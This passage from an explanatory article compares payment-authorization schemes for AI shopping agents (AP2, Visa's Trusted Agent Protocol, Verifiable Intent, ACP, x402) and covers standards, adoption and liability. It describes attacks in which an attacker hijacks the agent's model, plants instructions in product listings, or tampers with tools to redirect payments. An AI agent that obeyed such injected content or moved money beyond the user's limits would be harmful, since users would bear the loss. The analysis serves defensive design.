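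Mandate limits are useful because they cap the loss at an amount the user has agreed to risk. Suppose the user signs a mandate for either of two pairs of shoes, one at $80 and one at $95, with a maximum of $100. A merchant who lies about the stock can gain at most $20, and the user still receives a pair of shoes. The same attacker could do far more harm with an agent that held unrestricted card details.

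A bound on one purchase does not limit what a merchant can gain from many customers. At $15 each, one false sentence that misled 10,000 agents would earn the merchant an extra $150,000, and all the mandates and receipts would be valid. A mandate that listed only the $80 pair would prevent the switch if the user had chosen that pair before the agent read the merchant's claim.

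## Other ways to authorize an agent's payment

AP2 relies mainly on the user's signature, while other payment schemes rely more on the agent's identity, the shopping platform or the software wallet that holds the money. Buying the $95 shoes from Alpha Shoes with a user limit of $100 works differently under each scheme.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Websites usually identify automated visitors by their network address and the name their software gives. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* points out that visitors can fake both. Visa's protocol adds a signature to each request:

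1. The shopping agent's software signs its request to Alpha's website. The signature comes with a key identifier, a time window, a single-use number and a tag for either browsing or paying.
2. Alpha, or the company that delivers its web pages, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, as VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes.
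3. To do so, it rebuilds the signed text from the request and applies the agent's public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*.
4. The agent can also send payment details and a token from Visa that identifies the customer. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* explains that the customer data repeat the request's single-use number, which ties the two together.

The registry gives Alpha a reliable source for the agent's key, which A2A's signed cards lack. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* also promises that a merchant can verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act". That promise is too strong if an attacker controls the agent's model, because the agent's software would sign the attacker's requests with its genuine key, and Alpha would see a payment request from an approved agent. The signature also doesn't give Alpha the user's $100 limit. The attacker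 could buy anything that the payment credential allows, so the protection depends on how narrowly the card issuer or the agent's provider has limited that credential.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google designed Verifiable Intent to work with AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes it as a chain of credentials that provides evidence that an agent stayed within the authority a person gave it. For the shoes, the card issuer would sign a credential for the user, the user would sign the terms of the purchase and name the agent, and the agent would sign the $95 order. Like AP2's mandates, the credentials use selective disclosure, so Alpha and the payment companies could each check the parts they need.

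A hijacked agent would have about as much freedom within the signed terms as under AP2. In *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills*, a blog post that promotes another product, Pico (2026) notes that the specification acknowledges this limit. The scheme proves that the cardholder authorized the agent, but not that the agent deserves trust.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) does not need a signed statement from the user. The merchant's payment company issues a restricted token instead:

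1. The user saves a card in ChatGPT and selects the shoes there.
2. OpenAI prepares a one-time payment request. It sets the maximum charge and the expiry time from what the user selected, according to OpenAI's *Key concepts*.
3. OpenAI sends the request to Alpha's payment company, which returns a token limited to those terms.
4. OpenAI passes the token to Alpha, and Alpha uses it to complete the sale.

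OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* names Stripe's Shared Payment Token as the first compatible version. If ordinary code copies the price from the user's selection, an attacker who controls the model cannot raise the maximum to $1,000 or use the token twice. The attacker can still influence which shoes the user sees and selects, for example with a false claim about stock.

Alpha and its payment company have to trust OpenAI's account of what the user selected. If an intruder changed the amount inside OpenAI's systems, they would have no user signature to check it against. This flow also starts with a selection, so the user on the plane would have to choose the shoes before boarding. AP2's open mandates are more complicated, but they let the agent choose later.

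### x402

Coinbase's x402 protocol attaches a payment to an ordinary web request using 402, the web's long-standing status code for "Payment Required". *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes the exchange. The agent requests something, the server replies with code 402 and payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request.

Payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar. The agent's wallet signs a transfer authorization, commonly in a format called EIP-3009. Simplified, the one for the shoes would contain:

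```
from:         the agent's wallet
to:           Alpha's wallet
value:        95 dollars
validBefore:  expiry time
nonce:        single-use number
```

The signature stops anyone from changing the amount or the recipient, and the nonce stops anyone from using the authorization twice. But the authorization doesn't include the shoes, the user or the $100 limit. If the wallet signs whatever the agent's model requests, an attacker at level 3 can send the whole balance to their own address. A separate wallet with only $100 in it would cap the loss, as would spending rules that the wallet's own code enforces. *AgentBank* (2026) proposes putting the owner's spending rules into a program on the blockchain.

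x402 also suits shoes less well than digital services, which a server can deliver at once. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) cites research in which a buyer using x402's basic payment method could pay and receive nothing, or a seller could deliver without being paid. It proposes holding the money until the seller has fulfilled the order. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) concludes that x402 "is not yet fully secure by construction".

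| Scheme | Who signs or issues what | Who checks it | What an attacker controlling the agent's model can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's software signs each request | The merchant or its web provider | Buy anything the payment credential allows |
| Verifiable Intent | The card issuer, the user and the agent sign linked credentials | The merchant and payment companies | Choose badly within the user's terms |
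| ACP | The merchant's payment company issues a token on OpenAI's request | The payment company | Mislead the user about which shoes to select |
| x402 | The agent's wallet signs a transfer | The seller's server and the blockchain | Pay anyone, up to the wallet's balance or limits |

### Which schemes combine

Several of these schemes do different jobs, so they can be combined. Alpha could use Visa's protocol to recognize the agent, an AP2 mandate to check the order, and the ordinary card network to collect the money. At launch, Visa said its protocol would complement ACP and that it was working with Coinbase on x402, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. AP2 offers a code sample in which an agent pays through x402 while the user is away.

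Schemes that do the same job compete more strongly. *RAILS* (2026) places ACP and Google and Shopify's Universal Commerce Protocol in the same authorization and checkout layer. Stablecoins compete with cards to move the money. A survey of blockchain payments between agents, also titled *SoK* (2026), argues that card networks are a poor fit for frequent small payments because they authorize each one separately. That matters for an agent that buys thousands of database lookups but makes little difference to a single retail purchase.

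Visa and Mastercard compete for agent payments, but both build on Web Bot Auth, Cloudflare's proposed method for signing automated web requests. In September they were also working with the payments company Ant International to make their agent protocols interoperable (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

Combining payment schemes can leave a user's spending limit unenforced. Suppose a user signs an AP2 mandate for $100 and the agent pays from an x402 wallet. If the wallet never checks the mandate, a hijacked agent can ignore it and send the money directly to the attacker. Whichever program releases the money therefore has to receive the limit and enforce it. Two papers from November, *Signed but Unbound* (2026) and *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), are about this boundary between commerce protocols and crypto wallets.

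### Standardization at FIDO

In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. The FIDO Alliance (2026) divided the work between two groups. The Payments Technical Working Group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents. A new Agentic Authentication group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate actions to agents without handing over their passwords.

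Neither contribution has become a FIDO standard. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* calls them a foundation that members will evaluate and develop further, so the final specification may differ from AP2 version 0.2. *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (McConvey, 2026) reported in September that companies were releasing new shopping agents while FIDO and the card networks were still working on the frameworks.

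EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has its own draft framework. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes proposed "Intent Services" that would let merchants, banks and networks record and look up what a consumer authorized. This shared record might help with AP2's duplicate-purchase problem, but only if the companies also use it to track how much of each authorization the agent has already spent.

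### What is in use

Agents already make a small number of real card payments. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October and expected to double that number within months. Visa processed 281 billion transactions of all kinds in the year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, called the business "very small in the big scheme" of the company. Research that Mastercard cited in July put agents' share of global online purchases at 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value.

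Mastercard introduced payments by certified agents in Australia, Singapore, Hong Kong and Latin America in March, according to Caixin Global's *When AI Spends, Card Networks Scramble to Keep Payments Safe* (2026). China UnionPay followed in April with its own protocol and 19 partners. In Europe, Visa was still planning in November to extend its preparation programme to merchants and their payment companies, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026).

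An agent's live card payment may not use the newest protocol. Verifiable Intent is a version 0.1 draft, and PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reported only that Mastercard expected to add the standard to its agent payments service in the months after announcing it. ChatGPT was the first platform to adopt ACP, but Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* still labels the token that ACP uses a private preview. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 in August.

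Agents make many tiny payments on blockchains. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a Keyrock report that counted 176 million transactions worth just over $73 million between May 2025 and April 2026. The average was about 41 cents, which fits payments for data and computing better than retail purchases.

### Attack classes across seven protocols

Mao, Wang and colleagues compared AP2, x402 and five other protocols, mostly for blockchain payments. Their "ACP" is an unrelated protocol from the company Virtuals, and they left conventional card payments out of scope. From 142 papers, protocol documents and incident reports, they derived 12 kinds of attack in which a failure in one part of the system causes harm in another. They consider four the most immediate risks, which might affect the shoe purchase as follows:

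- **Prompt to transaction:** an instruction in a product listing leads the agent to sign a payment.
- **Tool to reasoning:** a price-comparison tool returns a false price, so the agent chooses the wrong shop.
- **Tool to transaction:** the agent chooses correctly, but a payment tool replaces Alpha's account with the attacker's.
- **Supply chain:** a plug-in that the developer installed contains hidden code that alters orders.

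The second and third need different defences. Checking the price against another source helps with a false price, but not with an account number that changes afterwards. That requires checking that the payment matches what the user or agent approved. The Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo covers part of the problem by tying a payment to a hash of the request it pays for, but a tool that altered the request before the server computed the hash would still succeed.

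No protocol in the survey covers all five of its areas (agent integrity, authorization, trust between agents, market manipulation and legal compliance). This is unsurprising because a payment protocol can't repair a hijacked model. The survey's ratings of individual protocols deserve less weight than its attack classes. For example, it describes AP2 in terms of payment intents and escrow rather than the open and closed mandates of version 0.2. Evidence is also thin for some of the 12 attacks, and Mao and colleagues call two of them more speculative.

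For trust between agents, the survey draws on Hu and Rong's *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, a comparison that covers A2A, AP2 and the Ethereum standard ERC-8004. Its categories are brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. An unsigned Agent Card is a claim, a signature under Visa's protocol is a proof, and the user's $100 limit is a constraint. An agent keeps its proofs and reputation when an attacker takes over its model, so of those three examples only the limit still restrains it. A stake, which is a deposit that a dishonest party loses, could compensate the user afterwards, but only if someone can establish what went wrong.

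### Who pays for the wrong shoes

Agents buy the wrong thing even when nobody is attacking them. Visa (2026) tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks in November, and the models failed 42.8% of runs. The best model passed 82.2% of its runs and the worst passed 28.9%. A model also failed if it didn't gather enough information about the customer to justify its choice, so not every failure was a wrong purchase.

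US law has not settled who bears the loss. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* notes that legislators wrote the existing rules for payments that people decide on, and that those rules may not suit agents. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a customer and a bank can agree in advance on a reasonable security procedure for bank transfers. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the customer is generally bound by a payment nobody authorized if the bank followed the procedure in good faith. A company whose hijacked agent passes every agreed check could therefore bear the loss.

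That rule mainly concerns business payments. For a consumer's credit card, the Truth in Lending Act caps liability for unauthorized use at $50. But a user who appointed the agent, set a $100 limit and received the shoes would struggle to argue that a $95 charge was unauthorized. The user would have a better chance complaining that the goods were faulty or that the merchant lied about them.

The card networks have begun to write rules for agents. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with the network and to verify and authenticate the user's instructions. A bank can then question the company about a bad purchase, but these rules do not decide every dispute. Under ACP, the merchant remains the seller responsible for the payment, so a refund would presumably follow Alpha's usual process. A stablecoin transfer offers less recourse. *Agentic Settlement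 Protocol* notes that the blockchain payment systems in use lack a way to reverse payments.

A signed mandate, together with the receipts, is strong evidence when a purchase breaks the user's terms. When the purchase is within the terms, the mandate helps Alpha and the bank more than the user, because it proves the user gave the agent this authority. *RAILS* adds that neither AP2 nor x402 determines whether the agent met its obligation.

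If Alpha lied to the agent about its stock, the mandate doesn't record the lie. To recover the money, the user would need a copy of the listing the agent read, saved by software that neither Alpha nor the agent's model could alter.
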